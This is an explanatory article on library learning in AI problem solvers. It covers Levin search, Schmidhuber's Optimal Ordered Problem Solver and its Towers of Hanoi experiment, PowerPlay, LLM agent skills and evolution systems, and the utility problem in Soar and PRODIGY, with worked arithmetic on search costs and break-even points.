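# Reusing earlier solutions: from the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver to program libraries and agent skills

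## How stored solutions can speed up a search, and what they cost

Library learning is a family of AI methods in which a problem solver stores the solutions it finds and builds later solutions out of them. Its library may contain programs, fragments of programs, proven lemmas or written procedures. Researchers hope the solver will get faster with experience, much as a programmer who has written a sorting routine can call it instead of writing it again. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) searches exhaustively through short programs and keeps the ones that worked. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) compresses its old solutions into new functions. More recently, agents built on language models have begun to write "skills" for themselves, as code or as plain instructions. In all of these methods, a stored item shortens the solutions that use it but adds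 one more option to every search, including searches where it doesn't help.

### Program search

Program search solves a task by generating candidate programs and testing them until one passes. The solver builds each candidate from primitives, the instructions or functions it has from the start, such as adding two numbers or taking the first element of a list. For a sorting task, the test can be five jumbled lists with their sorted versions, and a candidate passes if it sorts all five. For a theorem, the test is a program that checks proofs.

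The number of candidates the procedure may have to test grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If the solver can choose among b tokens at each position and the solution is d tokens long, there are b^d strings of that length to try. Ellis and colleagues similarly estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the size of the program. With ten primitives, there are 100 candidates of two tokens, 10^8 of eight tokens and 10^16 of sixteen. A machine that tests a million candidates per second would take under two minutes to test all the eight-token programs and about 300 years to test all the sixteen-token ones.

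### Levin search

The time a search takes depends on how long each candidate runs, as well as on how many candidates there are. Some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. A solver that runs its first candidate to the end before trying the second may therefore run forever.

Leonid Levin published a solution to this problem in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces it with the example of someone who has two algorithms for a task and does not know which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this idea to all programs. Since there are infinitely many, they cannot have equal shares of the time, so a program l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of it. More generally, each program gets time in proportion to its probability, and these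 probabilities together are the searcher's bias.

In Schmidhuber's procedure, the search starts with a time limit T and runs and tests every program for at most that program's probability times T. If none passes, the search doubles T and begins again. For example, a search might have three programs to test. A has probability 1/2 and never stops. B has probability 1/4 and stops after three steps with a wrong answer. C has probability 1/4 and solves the task in six steps.

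| Time limit T | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 (wrong answer) | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 3 (wrong answer) | 6 (solved) |

The search takes 53 steps, and nearly half of them fall in the last round, so repeating the early rounds adds little work. We can change the bias without changing the programs by swapping the probabilities of A and C and running the most likely program first. C then gets its six steps when T reaches 16, and the total drops to 19 steps.

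If a program has probability P and needs k steps to run, a Levin search generally finds it in k/P steps, to within a small factor. For an eight-token program over ten equally likely primitives, P is 10^−8, so the search takes about a hundred million times as long as running the program. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives this multiplier as the reason the method sees little practical use. The multiplier does not grow with the size of the problem instance, so the standard theory of running times treats it as a constant and ignores it. Schmidhuber replies that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe. A library of past solutions can speed up a Levin search only by reducing this constant, which it does by raising P for programs that resemble those solutions.

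### One stored fragment, in numbers

Suppose a solver with ten primitives finds the same three-token fragment in several of its solutions and stores it as a single new token. It now chooses among eleven tokens instead of ten. A later task has an eight-token solution that contains the fragment once, so the new token shortens the solution to six tokens. The table shows the number of candidates with the same length as the solution, assuming every token is equally likely.

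| Library | Tokens to choose from | Length of solution | Candidates | Compared with no library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 100 million | – |
| One useful fragment | 11 | 6 | 1.8 million | 56 times fewer |
| One useless fragment | 11 | 8 | 214 million | 2.1 times more |
| Ten useless fragments | 20 | 8 | 25.6 billion | 256 times more |
| One useful, nine useless | 20 | 6 | 64 million | 1.6 times fewer |
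| One useful, eleven useless | 22 | 6 | 113 million | 1.1 times more |

A useful stored fragment reduces the depth of the search and slightly increases its breadth. Because the size of the search grows exponentially with depth, this makes the search much smaller, but only while the library is small. If the library also holds eleven useless fragments, the extra choices they add at each step cancel the benefit of the useful one.

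The same gain can be measured in description length, the number of bits needed to write the solution down. Eight choices among ten tokens take 26.6 bits, and six choices among eleven take 20.8. Each bit saved halves the search, so saving 5.8 bits gives the same factor of 56. Several later systems use description length to decide what to store.

A solver can tolerate some useless entries if it gives library entries a lower probability than primitives. If all ten entries together get only 5% of the probability at each step, a solution made purely of primitives becomes about 1.5 times harder to find, compared with 256 times harder under equal probabilities. A six-token solution that calls one of the ten has a probability of about 1 in 26 million, still nearly four times better than with no library. DreamCoder trains a neural network to set these probabilities for each task. Ellis and colleagues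 say the library reduces the depth of the search at the expense of breadth, and the network then reduces the breadth.

### The break-even condition

Savings on one task can be lost over a series of tasks. In the equal-probability example, the fragment saves about 98 million tests on a task where it fits and adds about 114 million on a task of the same length where it doesn't. It therefore has to fit more than 54% of the tasks to reduce the total number of tests. The threshold is this high, despite a 56-fold gain when the fragment fits and only a 2.1-fold loss when it doesn't, because the total depends on how many tests are saved or added, not on the ratios.

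Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEvolver*, write the general condition for a language-model agent that revises its own tools while it works. Let c₀ be the cost of doing a job without the stored item, c₁ the cost with it, C the one-time cost of developing and evaluating it, and n the number of later uses. The net saving is

n(c₀ − c₁) − C.

The item gives a net saving only if c₁ is below c₀ and n is large enough. The resources used must all be measured in one unit, such as seconds or tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write), and the results must be equally good. One of their own examples shows how large n may need to be. Their agent rewrote a tool that measures the brightness of a game image, and the median time per call fell from 1,346 to 941 milliseconds, in three trials of each version. If the rewrite had taken ten minutes, the new version would have needed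 about 1,480 calls to save that much time. They could not establish how long the rewrite actually took, so they rightly decline to name a break-even point.

The term c₁ has to include the effort of finding the item in the library. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) made the same point about a solver that learned rules for steering its own search, arguing that the benefits of applying the rules must outweigh the effort of checking whether they apply. Finding items still takes time in current systems. In *SkillLens* (2026), an agent's total retrieval time rose from 18 to 59 minutes when its starting stock of skills grew fourfold.

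Few break-even points have been measured for agents' skills so far, and they vary widely. In *SkillMOO* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a language model pruned and rewrote the written instructions that a coding agent loads for a task. The optimisation cost between $1.76 and $13.73 per task, which would take 5 to 682 reuses to recover, with a median of 45. This calculation uses the saving per run relative to the original, unpruned instructions. On every task, runs without instructions were cheaper still on average, so the optimisation cost is never recovered relative to those runs. However, the mean pass rate was 39% with the optimised instructions, compared with 21% without any.

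In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents write the skills themselves, either before attempting a task or after a first run. On a subset of twelve tasks, later runs with a skill used at least as many tokens and cost at least as much as runs without one, so no number of reuses would have recovered the tokens and money used to write it. Later runs did take less time, and the time saved matched the time needed to write the skill after 14 reuses for skills written beforehand and 9 for skills written after a first run. Scores fell slightly with both kinds of skill.

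### Gains that compound

A stored fragment that makes later searches 56 times shorter gives a one-time gain, after which the solver stays at the higher speed. Compounding is a stronger effect, in which stored solutions make new ones faster to find, and those new solutions, once stored, speed up later searches in turn.

An example with ten primitives and three tasks shows how much stored solutions can shrink a search. The first task's solution is three primitives long, so the solver finds it among 1,000 candidates and stores it. The second task's solution uses the first solution three times, which makes nine primitives. With the stored solution as an eleventh token, the solver needs a program of only three tokens, so it has 1,331 candidates instead of a billion. The third task's solution uses the second solution three times, which makes 27 primitives. The solver then has 10^27 candidates without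 a library, about 2.4 billion (11^9) if it stored only the first solution, and 1,728 (12^3) if it stored both.

Ellis and colleagues report a real case of such layering in DreamCoder, which took under ten minutes of search to find a program that sorts lists. The program makes five calls to functions in DreamCoder's library. One of these functions returns the nth largest number in a list, and it uses functions for the maximum and for filtering that the system had learned earlier. Written in the original primitives, the program has 32 calls, and by their estimate brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

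The three-task example works because someone put the tasks in a convenient order. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his solver depends on this. It does not invent easier preliminary tasks for itself, and a badly chosen series can take more search than the final task alone. Reuse can help only where tasks are related, because most possible pairs of programs have nothing in common that could shorten the search for one given the other. He argues that tasks set by teachers and engineers usually are related. He also expects the useful parts of old solutions to become harder to find as the store grows.

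### Direct and soft reuse

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a study of language models that store lemmas, distinguishes direct reuse from soft reuse. In direct reuse, the kind described so far, the solutions to at least two tasks contain the stored item verbatim or call it by name. In soft reuse, the solver uses the item as a model and edits it for at least two tasks, as a programmer might copy an old script and change a few lines.

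Soft reuse can save as much search as direct reuse. If a new eight-token solution differs from a stored one in a single token, the solver has 80 edits to try (eight positions times ten tokens) instead of 10^8 programs. If it has a thousand stored solutions and doesn't know which to start from, it has 80,000 edits to try, which is still far fewer. But soft reuse is harder to prove, because an edited copy is harder to recognize than a call. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measure it by the share of a lemma's words that one would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear, in order, in the finished proof. They don't count insertions, since a lemma is normally only part of the proof.

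### Telling reuse from extra computation

Most papers on library learning with language models report that a system with a library solves more tasks than one without. Higher accuracy cannot show that reuse caused the improvement. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) points out that accuracy also depends on the solver, since a weak solver may fail to use an excellent library and a strong one may solve the tasks without using the library at all.

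A system with a library also tends to use more computation, because it writes items, checks them and retries. Extra attempts alone raise the success rate, so a compute-matched comparison gives the systems with and without a library the same amount of computation. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, made this comparison for TroVE, a system in which a language model stores Python functions for later mathematics problems. The published success rates were 20% for TroVE and 12% for the same model without a library. The model without a library reached 24% when it was allowed the same 15 model calls per problem as TroVE. TroVE reached 22% in their rerun, and 25% after they corrected a flaw in how it selected its answers. Nearly all of the apparent benefit had come from the additional calls.

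An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed, so everything else must stay the same. In a test by Peng and colleagues on four tasks, skills that the agent had written before starting raised its mean score by 4 points over working without any. An empty skill file, with the same prompt and the same fresh start, raised the score by 20. These were single runs, so they don't establish that empty files help agents. But the 4-point gain is weak evidence that the skills themselves helped, because the prompt and fresh start alone can move the score by 20.

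Even a gain that passes both tests may come from items that each helped only once. Writing a lemma on the way to a proof can help by breaking up the work, and it would help just as much if the solver discarded the lemma afterwards. Checking for reuse therefore requires counting the solutions in which each item appears. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count an item that appears in n + 1 solutions as having n reuses, so a lemma that appears in a single proof has none.

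## The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver and its Towers of Hanoi experiment

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, is a Levin search that stores successful programs so that later programs can build on them. Schmidhuber published it in 2002, with a guarantee about its search time and an experiment on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. By his calculation, a stored program made one of the later searches about a thousand times faster. Readers can use the published probabilities to calculate how much of that gain came from the stored program and how much from the programmer's choices.

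### Earlier ways of learning from solved tasks

Plain Levin search starts every task with the same probabilities, so experience does not make it faster. In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic probability theory, proposed updating the probabilities after each solved problem and training a solver on increasingly difficult problems. He measured the step to each new problem by its conceptual jump size, the running time of a solution divided by the probability the solver currently assigns it. This is the same k/P that determines how long a Levin search takes. A problem that is out of reach for an untrained solver may be a small jump for one that has already solved the right problems.

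Adaptive Levin Search, which Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering published in 1997, applied this idea in a simple way. When a search finds a program that solves the task, the method raises that program's probability and lowers the others. The programmer sets the size of the change with a learning rate. A restricted variant solved tasks in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The standard learning methods of the time could not solve these tasks.

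Schmidhuber later criticised the method because nothing justifies one size of change to the probabilities over another. Probabilities have to add up to one, so raising one program's probability lowers the others'. If a change raises one program from 1% to 99%, every other program becomes about 100 times less likely, and a task that needs one of them takes about 100 times as long to solve, because the solver has overfitted to its earlier tasks. The rule for changing the probabilities is also fixed in advance, so the method cannot learn a better one.

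### How OOPS stores and reuses programs

OOPS saves a successful program in memory that later programs can read and run but not overwrite. Schmidhuber calls such a program frozen. The solver starts with instructions for calling a frozen program, copying it into working memory, editing the copy and running the result. A candidate program that uses these instructions fails if nothing has been frozen yet, but it may succeed once a suitable program has been.

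Freezing a program adds nothing to the list of instructions the search chooses from, so it doesn't widen every search as a new token would. It also leaves the probabilities of all other programs unchanged. However, a candidate that uses old code needs extra instructions to first compute the frozen program's number or address.

For each new task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches. One tries the most recent frozen solver and its extensions, which append new instructions to it. The other tries fresh programs, which may still call or copy anything in the store. Both are Levin searches under a shared time limit, which doubles whenever neither succeeds. As soon as either finds a solution, OOPS freezes it and moves on to the next task.

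The basic version of OOPS looks for a single program that solves all the tasks so far, so it has to test a program written from scratch on every one of them. It can test an extension of the frozen solver on the new task alone, because it runs each candidate while writing it and adds an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code. On an old task, the frozen solver finishes before reaching that point, so the added instructions never run and can't break the earlier solution.

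Building programs this way also allows a less obvious form of reuse. A running candidate can change the probabilities of the instructions that will follow. For example, it might begin by making every instruction in frozen program 2 more likely in the rest of the candidate. The change applies only to candidates with that beginning, and the search undoes it when it moves on to others. In effect, the search can try different ways of searching and give each one time according to its probability.

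Because memory is limited and each candidate program changes some of it, OOPS has to undo those changes as it searches. It explores programs as branches of a tree, adding an instruction, running it, and backtracking if the candidate causes an error or uses up its share of the time. It then restores only the memory cells that the candidate changed, which takes no longer than running the candidate did.

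### What the guarantee covers

Schmidhuber calls a search bias-optimal if it spends no more time on any candidate than the candidate's probability times the total search time. More generally, a search is n-bias-optimal if, within any total time T, it solves every task that has a solution p with

t(p) ≤ P(p) · T / n,

where t(p) is the time needed to create, run and test p. Suppose a solution has a probability of one in a million and takes ten steps. A bias-optimal search finds it within 10 million steps, and an 8-bias-optimal search within 80 million.

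By Schmidhuber's count OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, with three sources of delay that each cost at most a factor of 2:

- **The split between extensions and fresh programs.** If the solution lies in one half, the time spent on the other half is wasted, which at most doubles the search.
- **The doubling of the time limit.** The earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so repeating them at most doubles the search. (The last limit can also be almost twice as high as necessary, which this count leaves out.)
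- **The restoring of memory.** Undoing a candidate's changes takes at most as long as running it.

On real machines, measuring time and switching between tasks slow the search further, and he expects a total slowdown of less than about 100.

The overview article *The New AI* points out that this guarantee, unlike the standard theory of running times, takes constant slowdowns into account. But it holds only relative to the probabilities, so the factor 1/P can still be huge. The guarantee also provides no method for choosing instructions that keep this factor small.

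The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of tasks. OOPS gains from its store when the best program that uses old code is much more probable than the best program that doesn't. Whether such a program exists depends on the earlier tasks. If the store is useless for a task, the guarantee only limits the time lost.

### The tasks and the instructions

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, n disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and more than a billion for thirty, but a short recursive program can produce the moves for any n. It calls itself to move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then calls itself again to move the n − 1 disks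 on top of it.

Earlier learning programs had solved the puzzle for up to three or five disks, and according to Schmidhuber the AI planners of 2002 tended to fail with more than 15. The planners search through sequences of moves, which soon become too long, while OOPS searches for a program that generates the moves. The conference version, *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (Schmidhuber, 2002), presents OOPS as the first general system to learn a solver for any number of disks.

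Given only the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and 71 instructions, OOPS could not solve it for more than three disks in a week of computing on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore gave it an easier series of tasks first, hoping to teach it something about recursion. In these tasks the program has to write n 1s followed by n 2s, so the correct output for n = 3 is 111222. The tasks needed two more instructions, which brought the total to 73.

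Each series had 30 tasks, and the nth task was to solve all sizes up to n with one program. The computer ran one to two million steps per second.

### What the search found

| Task solved | Steps so far | Time so far | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 2s, n = 1 | 480,000 | under 1 second | new, 2 instructions |
| n = 2 | 10 million | 10 seconds | extension |
| n = 3 | 100 million | 1 minute | extension |
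| n = 4 | 2.85 billion | under 1 hour | extension |
| n = 5 | 3 billion | a few minutes later | extension, about 25 instructions in all |
| n = 6 | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | new, 5 instructions |
| n = 7 to 30 | 30.7 billion | 20 milliseconds later | same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 30.7 billion | under 1 millisecond later | new, 1 instruction |
| 2 disks | 260 billion | over 1 day | new, 8 instructions |
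| 3 disks | 541 billion | 3 days | new, 10 instructions |
| 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion | 4 days | same program |

In the first series, OOPS initially solved new tasks by extending its existing program. Each extension handled one more case, and by the fifth task the program had grown to about 25 instructions without containing a general method. For the sixth task, finding a new program was faster than extending the old one. The new program has only five instructions and works for every n, so the remaining 24 tasks took almost no time.

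The five earlier solutions contributed nothing to this general solver. The search found it among the fresh programs, and it uses no frozen code. Schmidhuber notes this and adds that the tasks after the sixth did benefit from a stored solution.

The Hanoi series followed the same pattern. One instruction solved the single disk, an unusual eight-instruction program solved two disks, and the ten-instruction program for three disks worked for any number. The last 27 tasks needed no further search but still took a fifth of the total steps. Solving the 30-disk task alone took 33 billion steps.

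OOPS therefore solved 51 of the 60 tasks by running a stored program unchanged. This is the simplest form of direct reuse. It greatly reduces the computation each series needs, but it depends on two programs that happened to be general. We can judge whether a stored solution helped OOPS find a different one only from the effect of the first series on the second.

### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

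The Hanoi solver never calls the program for 1s and 2s, which would be no use for moving disks. It consists of these ten instructions:

`c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp`

The last seven instructions solve the puzzle by defining a procedure that swaps the roles of two pegs, calls itself for one fewer disk, moves a disk, swaps another two roles and calls itself again. The first three only prepare the search. `c3` produces the number 3, `dec` reduces it to 2, and `boostq` raises the probabilities of all the instructions in frozen program 2, which is the general solver from the first series. That program reads `defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp`, and the Hanoi procedure needs three of its instructions for recursion.

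The effect comes from how OOPS sets its probabilities. Each of the 73 instructions starts with a weight of 1, and a boost adds 73 to that weight. Before the Hanoi series, Schmidhuber boosted six instructions by hand: `c3`, `c4`, `c5`, `dec`, `boostq` and `by2`, which doubles a number. This brings the total weight to 511, so each of the six has a probability of 74/511, or 14.5%, and every other instruction has 1/511, or 0.2%. When `boostq` runs, it also boosts the five instructions of the frozen program. The total weight rises to 876, and each of the eleven boosted instructions has a probability of 74/876, or 8.4%.

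| Part of the program | Without the stored program | With the stored program |
|---|---|---|
| Opening (`c3 dec boostq`) | not needed | 0.3% for all three together |
| `c4`, `c3` and `c5` | 14.5% each | 8.4% each |
| `defnp`, `calltp` (twice) and `endnp` | 0.2% each | 8.4% each |
| Whole program | 4.5 × 10^−14 | 9.3 × 10^−11 |

The opening makes the program 330 times less likely, and the drop from 14.5% to 8.4% for three instructions makes it another 5 times less likely. But four instructions each become 43 times more likely, and together they raise the program's probability by a factor of about 3.5 million. The net gain is a factor of about 2,100. Schmidhuber gives a factor of "1000 or so". This is closer to the factor of about 1,030 we get from comparing the program with a search that has no boosts at all, where the seven instructions would have a probability of 9 × 10^−14.

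Both factors are calculated, because nobody ran the slower search to the end. Schmidhuber estimates that it would have taken several years instead of a few days, assuming it would not have found another, more probable Hanoi solver first. The only timed comparison is with the failed one-week attempt. OOPS had a general Hanoi solver after about three days with the easier series, including the 0.3 days spent on the 1s and 2s, but had none after seven days without it. This comparison cannot distinguish a speed-up of three from a speed-up of a thousand.

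Schmidhuber's experiment contains one transfer of this kind, from the first series to the second, and ends with the Hanoi series. Compounding would require the Hanoi solver to make a third kind of task faster to solve, and the solution to that task to do the same for a fourth.

### What the programmer supplied

Three of the most important instructions, `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp`, are building blocks for recursion that Schmidhuber wrote from simpler instructions. `defnp` starts a procedure that stops when its input is 0 and otherwise reduces the input by one, `calltp` makes the procedure call itself, and `endnp` closes the procedure and runs it. The solver therefore did not have to invent recursion in the first series, only to learn that these blocks were useful. The stored program made that information available in the second series.

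The hand-set boosts mattered at least as much. The instruction `c2` produces the number 2 directly, so it is a simpler name for frozen program 2 than `c3 dec`. But `c2` had no boost during the Hanoi series, so `c3` and `dec` together were about eleven times more likely than `c2` alone. Schmidhuber had also boosted `boostq` in advance, to express his belief that previously useful instructions might be useful again.

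Without any hand-set boosts, the shortest opening would be `c2 boostq`, with a probability of (1/73)², and the instructions `c3`, `c4` and `c5` would also be rare. By the same arithmetic, the whole program would have a probability of 1.8 × 10^−15. Writing the seven Hanoi instructions directly, without the store, would be about 50 times more likely. In this experiment, reuse through `boostq` helped only because the programmer's boosts had made that route more probable.

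The choice of instructions can matter more than both. Schmidhuber notes that, with hindsight, one could remove every instruction that the Hanoi procedure does not use. The procedure's probability would then be 1.2 × 10^−6, about 13,000 times that of the program OOPS found, and OOPS would solve ten disks in less than an hour without being given easier tasks first. He rejects this because the language would no longer be general and because his aim was to show how the method works.

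cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, a simplified re-implementation, goes a long way in this direction. Its language has only four instructions: one moves a disk, two swap the roles of pegs, and one calls the most recently stored program. The search tested 2,461 candidates to solve two disks and 3,232 to solve three, and the whole run up to eight disks took about 30 milliseconds. Here the solver does call earlier programs: from three disks upwards, each size uses the solution for the size below. With so small a language there are only 4,096 programs of six instructions, compared with about 10^13 programs of seven instructions in Schmidhuber's.

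### Limits of the method

OOPS depends on a well-chosen series of tasks because it freezes nothing until a whole task is solved, even if a candidate program splits the problem into parts while it runs. If OOPS had been given only the Hanoi puzzle, nothing would have made it solve the task of 1s and 2s first. Schmidhuber chose that series after seeing the solver fail.

Old code becomes harder to find as the store grows, so Schmidhuber expects much of the content of later programs to be knowledge about how to use earlier ones. The Hanoi experiment hardly tested this difficulty, since the useful program was number 2. If it had been number 11, the solver could have opened with `c3 by2 by2 dec boostq`, which doubles 3 twice and subtracts 1. The two extra instructions would have made the solver about 48 times less likely and cut the gain from 2,100 to about 44.

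The search also has to undo everything a candidate does. This works for a puzzle or a simulated robot arm, but a physical robot may not return exactly to its earlier position. In such cases OOPS is only a heuristic, and its guarantee no longer holds.

Faster computers are of limited help because each extra bit in a solution doubles the search. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, might find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps within a minute. An additional 300-bit program would stay out of reach for centuries. Large problems are therefore feasible only if earlier solutions break them into steps that each need a short enough new program.

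### PowerPlay: a solver that sets its own tasks

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) addressed the dependence on a teacher by letting the solver invent its own tasks. PowerPlay searches for pairs of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts the first pair for which it can verify that the old solver fails the new task and the changed solver passes both the new task and all earlier ones. It then searches for the next pair. A new task can also be to solve an old problem with less time or memory.

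One version of PowerPlay runs on OOPS. Each candidate program has three parts, which propose a task, modify a copy of the solver, and try to demonstrate that the new solver meets the conditions. When a candidate succeeds, the system freezes it along with its task and the new solver, so later candidates can read and edit all three. Searching for tasks as well as solutions enlarges the space of candidates, but it may shorten the time between advances because the system can choose a task with an easy solution.

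This freedom could lead to an endless series of trivial tasks, each solved by a previously unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber answers that memory eventually runs out, which forces the system to solve several tasks with the same code. He expects reuse to begin earlier, because tasks that old code can partly solve will often be the quickest to find. He also expects new tasks to become harder to invent over time. The accumulated skills may speed up the search when tasks are set from outside, but he concedes that they may also slow it down.

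In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tested PowerPlay with small neural networks. In the main experiment, a network with 1,120 connections moved a small window across a photograph of Lugano. Each task was to make a series of movements and end in a particular internal state. Within eight hours on an ordinary computer, the network learned 340 tasks it had generated itself, of which 67 were new skills and 273 simplified the network.

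A typical skill used about 600 connections, but learning a new one changed only 2.9 connections on average. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the system reuses much of what it has learned. The skills do overlap heavily, but this is weaker evidence that old skills make new ones easier to learn. PowerPlay takes whichever new task is quickest to find and check, and a change to few connections is quick to check because it affects few old tasks. The low average therefore partly reflects which tasks the system picked. The experiment included no outside tasks, so it could not test whether a network trained this way learns them faster than an untrained one. Srivastava and colleagues left that question to future work.

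### Beating the best result so far

Optimisation problems provide a series of tasks that don't have to be set by a teacher or invented, because each task can be to improve on the best result so far. Schmidhuber describes a variant of OOPS for such problems. A new program only has to beat the current record, so it doesn't need to be tested on the earlier tasks. The search still spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program, and fresh programs can call or edit the older ones.

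AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works on the same kind of series with a language model in place of the exhaustive search. It keeps earlier programs and their scores in a database and shows several of them to the model, which proposes a change to one (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). On many of the mathematical problems, each new program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The database also keeps a varied set of programs so that the search does not depend only on the latest success. The reuse is mostly soft, since the model edits old programs and takes ideas from them, and there is no guarantee like that of OOPS. In an ablation, the system gave the model the same initial program every time. With the same computation and three runs per setting, this version did worse than the full system on both problems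 tested, fast matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one.

Newer work suggests that the benefit depends on the problem and the budget. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Sampling independently from a language model, with no reuse, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the counts are uncertain, but the result shows how much repeated sampling alone can achieve. On one problem, search within the old formulation had lowered the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. A better formulation by the researchers lowered it to 0.3482 with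 every method.

These systems mostly begin each problem with an empty database, so any gain from reuse stays within that problem. In *EvoMem*, Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) added a memory that carries over between runs. After a run, their system turns the changes that worked into short pieces of advice, and in later runs it shows the model up to three pieces before each change. To test transfer between tasks, they excluded advice that came from the same benchmark. On average, the memory improved the results or sped up the search in most settings, but the effect varied from task to task.

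## When stored rules slow a solver down

OOPS had stored only a handful of programs when it solved the Towers of Hanoi. Some solvers of the 1980s and 1990s learned far more, which they stored as rules. They compared every rule with each new situation, and sometimes this took longer than the search the rules saved. Researchers call this the utility problem. The macro-operators of the same period largely avoided it.

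### Macro-operators

A macro-operator is a sequence of moves that a solver stores and uses as a single move. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) built complete sets of them for several puzzles, including Rubik's Cube and the Eight Puzzle. In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles and one empty square fill a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. It is hard to place a new tile without disturbing the ones already in place. Korf's macros move those tiles but return them to their places by the end of the sequence.

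The solver first brings the empty square to the centre and then places the tiles one by one. Suppose tile 1 is in the middle of the top row and belongs in the top left corner. The macro for this case is right, down, left, up. The tile to the left of the centre moves right, the tile in the corner moves down, tile 1 moves left into the corner, and the tile in the centre moves up. Tile 1 is now in place and the centre is empty again.

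The solver needs one macro for each wrong position of the empty square and of each tile it places. The empty square can be in eight wrong positions, tile 1 in seven, tile 2 in six, down to two for tile 6. Once tile 6 is placed, the last two tiles are correct. These 35 macros solve all 181,440 arrangements, in 39.78 moves on average. Ten people in an earlier study averaged 38. Korf's program finds all the macros in a single search from the finished puzzle. By his analysis, this search takes about as long as solving one arrangement without macros. For the standard Rubik's Cube, the program learned 238 macros in under 15 minutes. Korf estimated that solving one cube by brute force would take 700,000 years on average.

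Looking up a macro takes almost no computation, because the position of the next tile determines which one to use. The method works only if the parts of a puzzle can be ordered so that a move's effect on each part depends only on that part and the ones before it. The macros are also fixed sequences of moves, without the recursion that OOPS's solver used. In Korf's table for the Towers of Hanoi, the macros for the first three disks take one, three and seven moves, and their length roughly doubles with each further disk.

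### How Soar and PRODIGY made rules

Most problems don't have such a convenient structure, so the solver has to find out which stored items apply. Soar, a general problem-solving system, stores its knowledge as if-then rules and the current situation as a set of facts. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it sets a subgoal and searches for an answer. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how Soar then turns the answer into a new rule, called a chunk.

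Soar builds the chunk by tracing the answer back to the facts that produced it. In a simplified example, the search starts with facts A to F and produces the answer J. J followed from two intermediate results, which followed from C, D, E and F. The new rule is "if C, D, E and F, then J". It leaves out A and B, which Soar examined but didn't need. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables, so the rule applies to similar situations. When one comes up, Soar gets the answer in one step without a search.

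PRODIGY, a planning system, learns rules about which choices to make. It uses explanation-based learning, which proves from a description of the domain why a choice succeeded or failed, and turns the conditions used in the proof into a rule. For example, a planner might put block A on block B and then have to remove A to put B on C. It could learn from this to put B on C first.

Macros reduce the depth of a search, while PRODIGY's rules reduce the number of options at each step. If a rule always eliminates one of four options, a search ten steps deep has 59,049 paths instead of about a million. But the solver has to test the rule at every step, including those where it doesn't apply. Soar likewise compares all its rules with the current facts in every cycle.

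### Discarding rules that do not pay

Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning method, measured the value of a rule by its utility:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost.

The break-even condition for an agent's tools counts a tool's running cost only when the agent uses the tool. Minton's formula counts a rule's matching time whenever the solver tests the rule. If a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies and takes 2 milliseconds to test, it has to apply in more than 4% of tests to be worth keeping. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) reports that most earlier systems of this kind did not evaluate the rules they learned. While solving problems, PRODIGY estimated how much time each rule saved and how much time went into testing it, and discarded rules whose testing time exceeded their savings.

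Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's account of PRODIGY reports that the system typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these, it solved block-stacking, robot-planning and job-scheduling problems two to three times faster than with no learned rules, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton's tests also showed that selecting rules was critical, as was simplifying them so that they were faster to test. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) cites Minton's work as one of several cases in which learned rules had made a solver slower overall.

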